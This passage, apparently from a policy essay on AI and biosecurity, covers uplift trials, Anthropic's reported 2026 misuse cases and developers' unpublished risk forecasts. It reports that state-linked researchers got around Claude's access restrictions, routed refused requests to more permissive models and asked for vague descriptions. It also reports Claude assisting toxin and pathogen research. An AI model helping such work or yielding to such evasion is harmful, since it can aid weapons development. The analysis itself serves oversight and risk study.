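The gap between models' performance on written tests and the practical help they give may already be narrowing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so participants' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, repeating the trial with current models could produce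 quite a different result.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

The trial also provides little direct evidence about state programmes, which have already overcome much of what held the novices back. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that experts are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than entirely new basic skills. They may also be able to explore more ideas. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can "raise the ceiling" by letting experts test and improve far more designs than before.

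No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of how much models help expert teams with novel work. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the novice trial, wrote in a post for the research organisation METR (2026) that experts are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define when the work is new, and that dangerous research needs stricter oversight. Even the novice trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

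Even a good trial could underestimate or overestimate a model's usefulness. METR's post notes that participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and that 40 per cent of them never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. Real weapons makers would have longer to learn. Ho and Berg point out that a trial can also exaggerate a model's usefulness if the organisers supply a laboratory that the participants would otherwise have had to find.

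Developers know about these limits. Reflection, a smaller AI company, had novices plan a hypothetical project with either its Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledged in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the results were not statistically significant and did not cover laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work. The company still used the results as one input to its risk assessment, and was only starting laboratory trials.

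A measured gain in skill would not increase the danger proportionally. Forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that they would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future version of the novice trial found a fivefold gain.

### The misuse cases of September 2026

Evidence of how people use models could in principle avoid the problems of testing. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude, or tried to, for research that could support biological weapons development. It said it knew of no private company that had published such evidence before. The table summarises what Anthropic reported.

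| Subject of the research | Link to a state | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Work planned at a military research institute | Classifiers blocked the grant requests; Claude later helped edit related research |
| Avian influenza | None described | Two weak models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, helped with planning, data and editing |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | State-associated laboratory | Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
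| Animal venoms | State-supported research programme | Helped build a catalogue and a design system |
| Toxins | National research programme | Helped with redesign and co-wrote progress reports |

Four of the five cases therefore had some connection to a state, but Anthropic did not tie any of them to a weapons programme. It called the people involved "working scientists" and said it was not claiming that they intended harm. It also withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot investigate the connections.

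Some details looked suspicious. The researchers or their intermediaries had evaded Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use Claude. In the chikungunya case, an intermediary service used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. In the toxin case, the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but can also mean that scientists want the best available tools for their careers. All the pathogens were existing public health threats, and armies study diseases to protect their own troops. Koblentz said nobody could determine what connection, if any, the work had to a weapons programme without knowing about the researchers' publications, their funding and whether the country had an active programme.

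The cases do not confirm that a model has reached the state-level tier. None of the biological cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, the models closest to Anthropic's threshold. There is also no comparison with what the scientists would have achieved alone. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves time, but it doesn't show that a laboratory can now do something it could not do before. Anthropic estimated that the help in the influenza case was limited and mostly clerical.

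They do not count against a forecast either. A capability can exist before anyone uses it for harm, and the most careful users are the least likely to appear in a company's records. A state could run a stolen model on its own computers, or use one from another developer. In the chikungunya case, the service accessed Claude partly through an arrangement under which Anthropic kept no record of the content. Anthropic's classifiers also blocked some of the most worrying requests, so what people obtained from Claude is a poor guide to what it could have provided without safeguards.

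The cases are better evidence of demand. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It took the findings as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls, not that Claude-aided biological threats were imminent. People working for states would probably try to use a future model that could greatly help a weapons programme, but the cases don't show when such a model will exist.

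### The forecasts that companies promised to make

Private forecasts could be better evidence of developers' foresight than the few they made in public, and both companies' policies called for private forecasts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to forecasting how risks would develop, to allow time to prepare safeguards. A dedicated team was to study how dangerous capabilities grow with scale, help create an internal "preparedness roadmap" and send a monthly report to OpenAI's leaders and board. OpenAI's Aleksander Madry described the same plan in a statement to the US Senate while the company was still writing the framework.

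If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach Critical, this framework also required it to have sufficient safeguards in place by the time the model got there. The framework gave the hypothetical example of OpenAI's team projecting that a model would reach Critical in cybersecurity "within six months".

When a model approached that level in August 2026, the public got 25 days' notice. OpenAI had replaced the 2023 framework by then, but its pause in some work on Astra suggests that either its staff had made no such forecast or the company had not fully prepared for it.

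Anthropic made a narrower promise to include "informal forecasts" in each comprehensive assessment under version 2.2. These had to address whether further training and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities would improve its test results before the next round of testing. Anthropic said they would include estimates of the model's performance on the same tasks in that round. It called such forecasting an open research question and hoped to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them for judgements about risk.

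Neither company appears to have published these forecasts. This did not necessarily break a commitment, because OpenAI had promised its monthly reports only to people inside the company, and Anthropic's policy did not specifically require it to release its estimates. Some of Anthropic's public warnings may summarize its private estimates. The most likely example is its warning of a "substantial probability" that the model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet would need ASL-3, but that warning does not include a predicted score.

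Publishing the old forecasts now would probably reveal little of use to a weapons maker, since newer models have replaced the ones being forecast. OpenAI's forecasts would take some work to interpret, because in 2023 a model could also reach Critical by enabling anyone to make a known weapon, and the category included nuclear weapons. Anthropic's should be easier to score if its staff wrote down the results they expected on particular tests, because anyone could compare those numbers with the ones in later system cards without deciding what counts as crossing a threshold.
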